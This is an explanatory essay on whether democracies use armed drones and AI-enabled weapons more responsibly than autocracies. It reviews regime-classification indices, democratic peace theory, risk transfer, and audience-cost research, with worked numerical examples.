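# Does regime type predict responsible military use of autonomous systems?

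## What the question asks and how its terms are measured

Political scientists use the term *regime type* for the way a state chooses its rulers and limits their power. In a democracy, voters choose rulers in competitive elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press limit what those rulers can do. In an autocracy, those limits are weak or missing. Scholars of war have argued for decades over whether this difference affects how states fight. The debate widened after 2001, when the United States began firing missiles from remotely piloted aircraft, and again when armed forces started using artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets. Democratic governments that want rules for such weapons often look first to other democracies, assuming that democracies use them more responsibly.

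Theory does not settle whether democracies are more responsible in their military use of autonomous systems. Elected leaders answer to voters who bear the burden of war, which should make leaders careful, but uncrewed weapons spare voters most of that burden. Researchers therefore have to look at evidence, and they must first decide what counts as responsible use and which states count as democracies, since either decision can change the result.

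### Four outcomes that can come apart

A government first decides whether to use force at all, and how often. How it then fights determines how many civilians it kills or injures and how much of their property it destroys. After doing harm, it can answer for that harm or stay silent. It can also accept rules that bind it in future, through a treaty, a political declaration or a published policy of its own.

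A state can do well on one measure of responsible use and badly on another. Suppose a government orders 100 drone strikes in a year, which kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. The next year it buys better sensors and tightens its procedures, which halves the average to 0.2. Each strike now seems easier to justify, so the government orders 300 of them, and 60 civilians die. Its record has improved in deaths per strike but worsened in total deaths. Measures of accountability can also conflict, since a military may open a file on every complaint and punish nobody. Support for a treaty is perhaps the weakest measure, because a state that owns no armed drones gives up nothing by voting to limit them.

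*Restraint*, in the strict sense, means forgoing force, or limiting it to spare civilians, when more force was available. A government that holds back because it lacks the weapons to strike harder is not showing restraint. *Accountability* means disclosure, investigation, acknowledgement, compensation, punishment or a change of rules after harm has occurred.

### How researchers code a regime

The most widely used current source of data on regime type is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to score hundreds of features of its political system. Researchers use these scores to sort states into four types. In a closed autocracy, the chief executive faces no real multiparty election. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are unfair or lack the freedoms that would make them meaningful.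 An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law.

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sets numerical cut-offs for classifying states as democracies and liberal democracies. A state counts as a democracy if it scores above 2 on 0-to-4 scales for both multiparty elections and their fairness, and above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 electoral index. To count as liberal, it must also score above 0.8 on a second index, which covers checks on government and individual rights, and pass tests for access to justice and transparent enforcement of the law.

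Much of the statistical literature on war relies on the older Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* builds the score from six measures of how a state recruits its executive, how far other institutions constrain that executive, and how open political competition is. It suggests calling states at +6 and above democracies, states at −6 and below autocracies, and mixed regimes in between "anocracies". Researchers have not kept to these cutoffs, and Lührmann and colleagues cite a count of at least 18 ways of drawing a democracy line on Polity scores and at least 14 on the ratings of Freedom House, an American advocacy organisation that sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free.

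Four states that build or field AI-enabled weapons show how much rides on these choices.

The year of measurement matters most for the United States. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the later figure. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore moved the country from liberal to electoral democracy, with a mark to show that it might still belong in the higher class. Polity's scores have varied more. Pew Research Center notes the maximum +10 in 2015, and the Center for Systemic Peace then lists +8 from 2016, +5 at the end of 2020 (one point short of democracy), +8 again in 2021, and 0 from 20 January 2025. The Center based the last score on a finding of "unlimited executive authority", a much harsher assessment than V-Dem's. That score comes from a notice on its website, since the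 published dataset stops at 2018 and the project has lost its funding. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the country Free, at 81 points out of 100, down from 84. Depending on the source, an American drone strike in late 2025 was therefore the act of an electoral democracy, a free country or a non-democracy.

Israel's classification depends partly on which territory is counted. Nord and colleagues code Israel as an electoral democracy that lost liberal status in 2023, and they code the West Bank separately as an electoral autocracy and Gaza as a closed autocracy. The book chapter *How the Israeli Regime Is Classified?* traces most of the disagreement among scholars to how demanding a definition of democracy they use and whether they count only Israel within its 1949 borders or all the land it controls. Scholars who count all the land almost never classify the regime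 as a democracy. The chapter also reports that earlier releases of Polity gave Israel much higher scores for the 1960s to the 2000s than the current release does, so two studies of the same years can disagree because they used different releases. In 2018, the last year for which Polity published scores, Israel scored +6, exactly at the threshold for democracy.

The indices disagree about India. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy and don't mark it as a borderline case. Freedom House rates it Partly Free, as The Wire's *India and the Global Democratic Backslide* reported, and India's 2018 Polity score was +9, near the top of the scale. None of the three indices classes Turkey as a democracy. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House rates it Not Free, with a score of 32 out of 100, according to JAMnews' *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free'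 in updated Freedom House report*. But Turkey's 2018 Polity score of −4 places it among the mixed regimes, so a study that compares clear democracies with clear autocracies on the Polity scale would drop one of the main makers of armed drones.

Four of V-Dem's principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the 2026 report, call the breakpoints between regime types arbitrary and warn that states on either side of a breakpoint may be quite similar. It is therefore sensible to check a finding against more than one index and against the underlying continuous scores. The choice of index should also depend on the theory being tested. The online textbook chapter *The Democratic Peace* says that Polity emphasizes limits on the executive, while V-Dem also considers the right to vote and freedom of expression. As a result, the nineteenth-century United States scores at the top of Polity's scale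 for most of the period but closer to autocracy on V-Dem's. This matters because statistical studies of war often go back that far.

V-Dem's liberal democracy index includes a measure of whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing by the executive in practice. If a study that uses this index finds that liberal democracies investigate their armed forces more often, the finding is partly true by definition. Every index also measures what rulers owe to the people they govern, but the people exposed to drone strikes are usually citizens of other countries.

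### Drones, decision support and autonomy

An *armed drone* is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon, and a human operator normally steers it remotely. An *AI decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel are the best-known examples. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

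The line between autonomous weapons and other systems is blurred in practice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American definition of an autonomous weapon covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Critics object that this might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, and it does fit the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar. The paper instead proposes a test based on behaviour, under which a system needs special oversight if it cannot work without machine learning and that learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without a human supervisor. This test puts decision support and autonomous weapons in one class. The paper also notes that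 a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. Observers cannot tell from the damage which mode it used.

That is one reason most of the evidence comes from drones. A drone strike has a date, a place and usually a known attacker, and the record goes back more than twenty years. AI-enabled systems are newer, and many have never been used in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 such systems from public information for 2019 to 2024, of which 14 had been deployed.

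The analogy between drones and autonomous weapons is strongest for decisions to use force. Both keep a state's own soldiers out of danger, so autonomous weapons should affect leaders' willingness to strike in the same way drones have. The analogy fits decision-support software less well, because a pilot in a crewed jet may still drop the bomb. The software changes how many targets a headquarters can approve in a day.

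The analogy with drones is weaker still for civilian harm. A drone crew's mistakes come mostly from human misjudgement or faulty intelligence. Machine-learning models are also brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike those in which they were trained or tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A government that wants to spare civilians might therefore still kill them because it tested its software in the wrong conditions. Investigators can question a drone crew and replay the video, but they may be unable to reconstruct why a partly opaque model picked a target. A democracy's good record of investigating drone strikes therefore doesn't show that it could investigate strikes by autonomous systems.

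### Four obstacles to inference

Few states have used armed drones in combat, and even fewer have run long campaigns with them. With so few cases, adding or recoding a single country can reverse a statistical result.

The United States accounts for a large share of the record among democracies, so an apparent effect of democracy may be due to American wealth, American military bases, or the war the United States began against al-Qaeda in 2001. Researchers can at least rerun the comparison without the United States to see how much of the effect remains.

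The pattern of civilian deaths also depends on the kind of war, and a campaign against individual militants who live among villagers differs in this respect from a war between two armies along a front. If democracies have mostly fought the first kind and autocracies the second, a raw comparison would reflect the kind of war rather than the type of regime. The war between Russia and Ukraine, the heaviest drone war so far, is little help because Nord and colleagues code both countries as electoral autocracies, and Polity gave both +4 in 2018. A study that uses these categories therefore cannot attribute differences in the two countries' conduct to regime type.

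*Reporting bias* distorts comparisons between countries because harm is easier to discover in some than in others. Recorded harm equals actual harm multiplied by the share that is discovered. If an open state kills 100 civilians and its journalists, courts and aid groups document 80 per cent of the deaths, the record shows 80. If a closed state kills 300 and outsiders document 20 per cent, the record shows 60. The open state then looks a third worse, although it caused only a third as much harm. The ranking reverses in this way whenever the ratio between the discovery rates (here 4 to 1) exceeds the ratio between the true tolls (here 3 to 1).

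Discovery also depends on where the bombs fall. Russia is a closed society, but its strikes on Ukrainian cities land where prosecutors and foreign reporters can reach the site within hours. An open state's strikes on a remote district under militant control may be harder to discover. Discovery rates also change over time. Freedom House reports that the United States cancelled about 80.5 billion dollars of foreign aid in 2025, affecting thousands of groups in at least 129 countries. It expects the cuts to weaken human rights defenders and the independent media that carry information out of closed environments. A fall in recorded civilian deaths after 2025 could therefore result from less monitoring rather than fewer deaths.

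### What would count for or against a regime effect

If regime type has a real effect, it should appear when states with similar weapons fight similar enemies, and it should remain when the United States is excluded and when a different index is used. It should also appear within countries. If constraints on the executive produce restraint, a state that loses them should strike more freely or answer for less, even with the same weapons and enemies. The recent American downgrade is a possible test, though a change of president brought many other changes with it. For accountability, the most persuasive evidence would be a traceable cause, such as a court order, press investigation or legislative inquiry, that forced the military to make a disclosure it had resisted.

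Several findings would count against the claim that regime type predicts responsible use. Differences between regimes might disappear once researchers account for the kind of war. Democracies might differ more from one another than they do, on average, from autocracies. Or one country's conduct might vary widely from leader to leader while its coded regime type stays the same, which would suggest that policy and personality matter more than institutions. Regime type could also predict one outcome but not the others, so each outcome needs a separate assessment.

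Where outsiders can discover harm more easily in an open state than in a closed one, reporting bias raises the open state's recorded toll relative to the closed state's. If the open state's recorded toll is still lower, that is strong evidence that it caused less harm. A higher toll is weak evidence that it caused more until someone has estimated how much harm each state hid.

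## Democratic peace theory and the lower cost of uncrewed force

The expectation that democracies will be careful with force long predates drones. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that when the people who decide on a war must also fight it, pay for it from their own resources, repair the damage and carry the debt, they will be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game". His argument depends on these burdens falling on the people who decide, not on citizens being especially kind or wise. Uncrewed weapons weaken that restraint because they take away much of the fighting.

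Political scientists took up the idea in the twentieth century, after noticing that democracies hardly ever fight one another. According to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), Dean Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Scholars explain the pattern in two main ways. The institutional explanation is that leaders who face elections, an opposition and a free press risk their jobs by starting a costly or losing war, so they start fewer. A related argument concerns *audience costs*, the domestic political damage leaders suffer when they make a threat and then back down. The normative explanation is that people who settle disputes at home by argument and compromise do the same abroad and trust governments that they believe share the habit.

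### The claim that matters for drones

The *dyadic claim* is that democracies are peaceful towards one another, and the *monadic claim* is that they are more peaceful towards all states. When a democracy considers a drone strike, the target is almost never another democracy. Most targets have been militants in weakly governed or autocratic countries, so the question of responsible use depends on the monadic claim, for which the evidence is much thinner.

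*Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace* (Quackenbush and Rudy 2009) used four measures of democracy to test whether it affects how often states get into conflict and how likely they are to start it. The paper found strong support for the dyadic claim and "little, if any" for the monadic one. By contrast, *A Reassessment of Democratic Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis* (Boehmer 2008), using data from 1884 to 1999, found that democracies were less likely to initiate military conflicts and that political competition restrained them more than limits on the executive did. Maoz and Abdolali (1989) found no strong link between a state's regime type and its involvement in disputes, although democracies were less likely to escalate a dispute to war.

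Raw figures in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) suggest why the results vary. The data record, for each year, whether each state started a crisis with each other state. Between 1951 and 2006, democracies did so in about 3 of every 10,000 cases and autocracies in about 5. But the more autocratic of the mixed regimes, those with Polity scores from −5 to 0, also had a rate of about 3. Democracies rarely start crises with each other, and their rate includes those cases, so their rate against other states must be higher.

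*An interactive model of democratic peace*, by David Altman and two colleagues, finds that fatal disputes become less likely as the average level of democracy in a pair of states rises, so a very democratic state may live peacefully beside a mildly autocratic one. This finding offers little reassurance about campaigns in places without a democratic government.

### What the forty-seven-fold result covers

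The dyadic claim has survived extensive testing. The main remaining worry is that some other factor that democracies share keeps the peace between them. Erik Gartzke, for example, argued in 2007 that economic development, open finance and shared interests explain why advanced states rarely fight. Researchers cannot rule out a hidden cause because they cannot assign regimes to countries at random. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, instead asked how strong such a cause would have to be to explain the peace.

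The debate over smoking illustrates this reasoning. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a sceptic says that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both the habit and the disease. To explain the whole difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A gene carried by half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers could produce a fivefold difference at most.

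Imai and Lo used a sensitivity analysis of pairs of states to test whether a hidden factor could explain away the democratic peace, without assuming a particular equation for the relationship between democracy and conflict. They found that the factor would have to be 47 times as common in democratic pairs as in others. If 94 per cent of democratic pairs had it, for example, no more than 2 per cent of other pairs could. By their estimate, the finding is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer, and overturning it would require a far more powerful cause than any scholars have yet identified.

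The ratio of the conflict rate among other pairs of states to the rate among democratic pairs can rise even as democracies become more warlike, because the other pairs include every democracy paired with an autocracy. Suppose conflict breaks out each year in 1 of every 1,000 democratic pairs and 10 of every 1,000 other pairs, a ratio of 10. Democracies then buy drones and begin striking targets in autocracies, which raises the rate among other pairs to 20 per 1,000 while the rate among democratic pairs stays the same. The ratio is now 20, so the democratic peace looks twice as strong.

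Some evidence suggests that conflict outside democratic pairs drives the statistics. *Triangulating War* (2018) re-ran its model 19,856 times, leaving out a different pair of states each time. Of the ten pairs whose removal most weakened the democratic peace finding, only two were consistently democratic, four were typically a democracy and an autocracy, and four were typically two autocracies. The democratic peace can therefore be real and very robust while having no bearing on how a democracy treats people in a country such as Yemen.

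### Do voters restrain leaders at all?

Uncrewed weapons can only weaken a restraint that already exists, so it matters whether the mechanisms proposed by democratic peace theory work. Rosato (2003) examined these mechanisms in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* and concluded that none works.

Rosato uses history to argue against the normative mechanism. Liberal democracies took part in 66 of the 108 wars that states fought between 1815 and 1975 against colonies or peoples outside the state system, and he argues that almost none of the 66 was a war of self-defence or liberation. The United States also helped overthrow elected governments during the Cold War, including those of Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973.

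One way to test the institutional mechanism is to look at what happened to leaders after wars. Three of the four democratic leaders who lost a war also lost office, but none was imprisoned, exiled or killed. Of the 89 autocrats who lost a war, 31 lost office and 26 were imprisoned, exiled or killed. An autocrat considering a risky war may therefore have at least as much to fear as an elected leader.

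Rosato's points about the public are the most relevant to drones. Outside the two world wars, democracies lost more than 0.1 per cent of their population in only 6 per cent of cases, and in 60 per cent they lost less than 0.01 per cent. Most citizens of a democracy at war never know anyone hurt by it. Many democracies also rely on volunteers, whose families are less likely to protest than those of conscripts. Nationalism further reduces public opposition. Rosato counted 15 wars that the most militarily active democracies fought without having been attacked, and in 12 of them the public supported or accepted the war.

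Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic causality, selection bias, and the logic of the democratic peace*, replied that theories of this kind describe tendencies, so a list of exceptions cannot refute them. They also argued that Rosato had misread his own figures. If elected leaders fear punishment for defeat, they will mostly start wars they expect to win, so the data should contain very few democratic losers, and they contained only four. Rosato had partly anticipated this point by noting that democracies suffered heavy losses in 34 per cent of cases against 42 per cent for autocracies, a small gap if elected leaders choose much more carefully. Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, objected that Rosato had missed the dyadic logic of the theory, which concerns how two democracies deal with each other. This objection may defend the dyadic claim, but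 it does not support the monadic one.

The warning that drones make democracies readier to fight depends on Rosato's critics being right about why democracies held back before. If past casualties were low partly because leaders turned down operations that would have killed many of their own soldiers, leaders could now approve those operations with drones, which put no soldiers at risk. If Rosato is right that voters barely feel most wars, drones remove a restraint that hardly existed and should change little.

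### From silver bullet to boomerang

Sauer and Schörnig (2012) give the fullest version of that warning in *Killer drones*. They accept the optimists' premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war, not to refuse it outright, and that people who weigh costs will choose war if the costs fall far enough.

Democracies, in their account, want a military that is cheap, keeps its own soldiers alive and respects the law of armed conflict. Most of the wars they now fight are wars of choice, in which voters see little at stake and withdraw support when soldiers die without visible progress. Governments respond with *risk transfer*, which means shifting danger from their own soldiers to others, including civilians. The sociologist Martin Shaw set out the idea in a 2005 book on the Western way of war. A government can hire private contractors,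 or supply air power and equipment while local forces fight on the ground. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* describes how the Netherlands gave 25 million euros' worth of trucks, laptops and uniforms to more than 22 Syrian militias. Governments can also replace soldiers with machines. Cruise missiles and heavy bombs protect soldiers too, but they kill too many civilians to fit well with liberal norms.

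An armed drone seems to satisfy all three wishes. It costs less than a fighter jet, carries no pilot, and can watch a target for hours before firing. Sauer and Schörnig call drones the "silver bullet" of democratic warfare, and they think these advantages explain why democracies were so quick to build and buy them.

They then argue that each advantage can backfire. The savings may be illusory, since a single Predator or Reaper could need as many as 170 people to launch, control and repair it and to handle its imagery, and rivals can copy the technology for less than it cost to develop. Enemies who cannot reach the pilots may attack civilians in the pilots' home country. Pressure for speed pushes militaries towards weapons that choose their own targets, which makes it hard to say whom a court should hold responsible for an unlawful killing. Most seriously, leaders may approve missions they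 would have refused if soldiers were likely to die.

Their main example is Libya in 2011. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. White House lawyers argued that the air campaign did not amount to hostilities, partly because it involved no ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. According to E-International Relations, the Trump administration could then easily argue in 2019 that refuelling and intelligence support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen did not count either. The example shows that a legal check, like public opinion, can depend on danger to a state's own troops. But it is only one legal argument in one country, and because most of the aircraft over Libya had crews, it concerns low-risk war in general more than drones.

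### A worked case

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. An elected leader and an autocrat are each considering an attack on a militant camp, and destroying it is worth 10 points to each. A raid on foot would kill 15 of the attacker's soldiers. For each death, the elected leader loses 1 point, through lost votes and a hostile press, and the autocrat loses 0.2.

| | Raid by soldiers | Uncrewed strike |
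|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 10 − (15 × 1) = −5, so holds back | 10 − 0 = 10, so attacks |
| Autocrat | 10 − (15 × 0.2) = 7, so attacks | 10 − 0 = 10, so attacks |

Replacing soldiers with drones changes only the elected leader's decision. A researcher who compared the two states before they had drones would have concluded that democracy produces restraint, but would find no difference between them afterwards.

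The effect of drones also depends on the target's value. The elected leader will send soldiers only if the camp is worth more than 15 points, while the autocrat will send them if it is worth more than 3. For targets worth between 3 and 15, drones therefore change only the democracy's behaviour. Neither leader would have sent soldiers against a target worth 2, but both now attack it with drones. Both would have attacked a target worth 20 anyway, so using a drone saves each of them 15 soldiers. On this reasoning, the growth in democratic strikes should come mainly from middling targets that an elected leader would not have risked a platoon to hit.

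The least well-supported number in the example is the autocrat's 0.2 points per death. Rosato's figures on punished leaders give some reason to think that autocrats also worry about failures with heavy losses. If both leaders lost 1 point per death, both would hold back from the raid and launch the drone, so regime type would not predict either decision.

### Who pays for a war fought by machines

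In Sauer and Schörnig's account, voters care about soldiers' deaths. Jonathan Caverley reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who pays for the military. In a democracy, the voter with the median income earns less than the average, and so tends to favour public spending that richer people will mostly fund. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, traces this idea to a model from public choice economics, which Caverley applies to armies. An army that relies on infantry uses up the time and lives of ordinary people, while one that relies on aircraft and firepower mostly uses up tax money, much of it from the rich. The typical voter then gets military force at a discount, which creates *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the cost.

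This predicts that voters will knowingly back a less effective way of fighting. Suppose victory is worth 10 to the median voter. A campaign with many soldiers has a 60 per cent chance of success and costs that voter 4, for a net value of 2. A bombing campaign has a 40 per cent chance and costs 1, for a net value of 3, so the voter prefers bombing. *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2009) uses this reasoning to explain President Lyndon Johnson's reliance on firepower in Vietnam, which most historians had blamed on the army's bureaucracy and habits. A follow-up article, *Explaining U.S. Military Strategy in Vietnam*, defends the argument with evidence about what Johnson and his civilian aides knew. Caverley's later book, *Democratic Militarism*, adds statistics on public opinion and the cases of late Victorian Britain and Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

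Drones replace soldiers with machines to a greater extent than bombers do. Early drones removed the danger to their crews but still needed a lot of labour, with 170 people behind each Reaper. Software that picks out targets replaces some of that labour. If Caverley is right, more of this software should make force more attractive to the median voter, even where force works poorly.

Caverley disagrees with Sauer and Schörnig about the remedy. Sauer and Schörnig hope that open debate will make democracies reconsider their long-term interests. In Caverley's account, voters already judge their own interests correctly, so better information would not change their minds. By his logic, the remedy would be to make them share the burden of war, perhaps through conscription or a war tax that ordinary earners notice.

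### Reasons to expect restraint anyway

Uncrewed weapons lead to new attacks, but they also replace older methods, some of which were worse for civilians. During the air war over Yugoslavia, NATO pilots had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire. This protected the pilots but made their bombing less accurate, which put people on the ground at greater risk. A drone can fly lower and wait longer because it has no crew aboard.

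Whether uncrewed strikes reduce civilian deaths overall depends on how many replace operations by soldiers and how many are additional. Suppose a state used to carry out 10 ground raids a year, each of which killed 12 civilians, and now uses drones that kill 4 civilians per strike. Replacing the raids saves 80 civilian lives a year. If the state also launches 20 strikes that it would never have attempted with soldiers, those kill 80 civilians and cancel the gain. Neither proponents of democratic peace theory nor its critics can predict whether a real government would launch more or fewer than 20 additional strikes.

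Liberal norms may also restrain governments. Democracies profess that every person has rights, and Sauer and Schörnig cite research showing that democracies comply better than other states with the laws of war they have ratified. But they also report a ranking in which a democracy's own soldiers come before the other side's civilians. The Belfer Center essay *Democracy and the Necessity of Drones?* extends this reasoning, arguing that a state that must value each of its citizens must not send them to die where a machine would do, which makes drones "democratic weapons". The essay says the result may be the death of an innocent 12-year-old in Pakistan's tribal areas.

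The worked case shows how heavily such a norm would have to weigh civilian deaths to restrain an elected leader. Suppose the uncrewed strike is likely to kill 4 civilians, and the leader gives each of those deaths half the weight of a soldier's. The expected deaths lower the strike's value from 10 points to 8, so it goes ahead. At that weight, the leader would hold back only if the strike seemed likely to kill more than 20 civilians.

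Legal review could restrain leaders more than this political calculation suggests, because a lawyer who finds a strike disproportionate does not have to weigh that finding against votes. But it helps only if the lawyers are independent enough to object, and in the Libyan case government lawyers found a legal justification for the operation.

Open debate is a third ground for hope, and Goldsmith and colleagues make the best case for it. In their theory, leaders in competitive systems avoid decisions that an opposition could later attack as wrong, unnecessary or too costly. Soldiers' deaths can prompt such criticism, but so can a strike on a wedding party. However, they add that leaders find it easier to defend a conflict with an authoritarian regime as right, necessary and winnable. Most drones fly in such conflicts. Some institutional theorists also expect peace partly because a democracy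 must persuade its public before it mobilises, which takes time and makes surprise attacks difficult. A drone strike needs no mobilisation and usually depends on surprise. Monitoring groups such as Airwars can supply facts for a debate, but only after people have died.

Restraint can also come from inside the armed forces. In Afghanistan the American general Stanley McChrystal limited drone strikes to reduce civilian casualties. His successor, David Petraeus, largely revoked the limits, although the United States had the same form of government, weapons and enemy under both men.

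## Audience costs and whether uncrewed force creates them

Unlike the restraint Kant described, audience costs do not depend on voters bearing the burdens of war. Voters might disapprove of a broken threat just as strongly when machines do the fighting, so uncrewed weapons could leave the difference in audience costs between democracies and autocracies intact. That difference does not necessarily make democracies more responsible.

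### How a public threat becomes believable

In a crisis, each government knows how far it is willing to go, but its adversary does not. Both have reason to exaggerate, so private assurances of resolve have little credibility. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explained why a public threat can be more credible. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

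Some invented numbers show how audience costs work. Suppose that for two leaders, one elected and one autocratic, war would be 3 points worse than quietly giving up a disputed territory on the first day. Each week of public confrontation makes retreat 1 point worse for the elected leader, whom voters can remove, and 0.2 points worse for the autocrat. From the fourth week, retreat is worse than war for the elected leader, who will therefore fight if pressed. The autocrat doesn't reach that point until the sixteenth week. After four weeks, conceding is 0.8 points worse for the autocrat than it was on the first day, while fighting is 3 points worse, so the autocrat does better to concede.

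The adversary cannot see how bad war would be for the other leader, but it can see whether that leader stays in the crisis. A leader who would find war disastrous would be foolish to let audience costs build up, so most bluffers drop out early. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Observable military strength and interests have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account when deciding to enter it. He also suggested that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, which might reduce mistrust between democracies.

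### Keeping threats and sparing civilians

Fearon's theory concerns whether leaders carry out their threats and does not take civilians into account, so by itself it gives no reason to expect democracies to strike less often or more carefully.

It can even give a reason to expect the opposite. The elected leader's threat in the example is believable only because, after a few weeks, that leader will fight a war that would have been a mistake on the first day. If both leaders pass that point before either gives way, they fight a war that neither wanted at the start. According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011), Fearon expected war to be more likely when a democracy faces an autocracy, because the democracy has the stronger incentive to escalate.

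Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that audience costs can make a president prefer fighting a war that will not be won to backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs with a model in which countries expect to meet again, and their results were more mixed. Higher audience costs encouraged a state to start disputes but would also mean more peace overall, presumably because states avoid confrontations that neither side can easily leave.

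Suppose a president announces that drones will destroy a militia's headquarters unless it frees its hostages by Friday, and on Thursday the militia moves families into the building. Audience costs push the president to strike anyway. Pressure to hold back has to come from elsewhere, such as legal review or voters' horror at civilian deaths.

### Do voters punish the retreat or the threat?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that voters impose audience costs. In experiments within opinion surveys, some respondents read about a leader who threatened force in a crisis and then did not use it, and others read about a leader who never made a threat. Neither leader fought, so the gap in approval between the two groups measures the effect of the empty threat. Approval was lower for the leader who made the threat across a wide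 range of conditions, and the gap widened as the leader escalated further before backing down. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that this survey finding carries over to real politics, because a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and news coverage often does not. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs fell sharply when the president could cite new information that made backing down sensible.

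Tomz's comparison also mixes two reasons for disapproval, which Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated experimentally in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. Voters may punish a leader for being inconsistent or for threatening force at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. Suppose 60 per cent of voters approve of a president who stays out of a crisis, 52 per cent approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 40 per cent approve of one who threatens and backs down. Comparing the first president with the last gives an audience cost of 20 points. But approval is 8 points lower even when the president carries out the threat, so only 12 points are due to backing down.

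Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between this concern and dislike of threats varies considerably with a leader's constituency. A president who depends on hawkish voters risks more by backing down, while one who depends on doves risks more by making the threat. The belligerence cost is the more hopeful finding for responsible use because it gives a leader a reason not to threaten force. It would do less to prevent drone strikes if the voters who dislike threats mainly fear a war that kills their own soldiers.

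*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), a researcher's summary of joint work with Nicholas Sambanis, reports that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation. It concludes that existing research overestimates audience costs.

### Do democratic threats work better?

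Even if voters punish broken threats, democracies gain an advantage only if autocrats escape punishment. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that many do not. Most autocrats depend on officers, party leaders or relatives who can remove them. These people are an effective audience if they can act together, if they dislike a leader who backs down, and if foreign governments can see that the leader might fall. Acting together is the hardest condition to meet, because a leader who controls the secret police can punish the first person to complain. Saddam Hussein's subordinates had no chance to win over the security services. Soviet officials did, and they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 only after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control.

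Weeks tested this on 1,582 disputes between states from 1946 to 1999, measuring how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. Targets should resist less when they believe the challenger will fight. When she grouped all the autocracies together, democracies met less resistance, as earlier studies had found. When she separated the autocracies by type and controlled for power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, the advantage over most of them disappeared. The predicted probability of resistance was about 0.27 for both stable democracies and single-party states, 0.37 for military regimes, 0.44 for new democracies and 0.48 for personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls appointments and the security services.

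Her result is a problem for sorting states simply into democracies and autocracies. V-Dem's closed autocracies include both single-party states with powerful politburos and personal dictatorships, so a study that uses V-Dem's categories could miss the difference that mattered most in her data.

However, Downes and Sechser's *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) found that the datasets behind the claim that democratic threats work better contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. In these datasets, a border clash counts as a dispute even if neither government demanded anything, so a target that doesn't shoot back has not necessarily given in to a threat. When Downes and Sechser built their own record of military threats and outcomes, they found no relationship between regime type and success. Their criticism also applies to Weeks, who relied on one of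 the older datasets. When other researchers corrected coding errors in that dataset in 2017, the differences between regimes in how often targets resisted disappeared. Her argument that autocrats face audiences may still be right, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.48 is weak evidence for it.

Snyder and Borghard searched the histories of crises since 1945 for a case in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear example. In the 1956 Suez crisis, Britain issued the clearest ultimatum of any case they studied, but the public did not punish Prime Minister Anthony Eden for backing down. Where they did find some sign of audience costs, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, so hawkish voters may simply have punished the leader for defying them.

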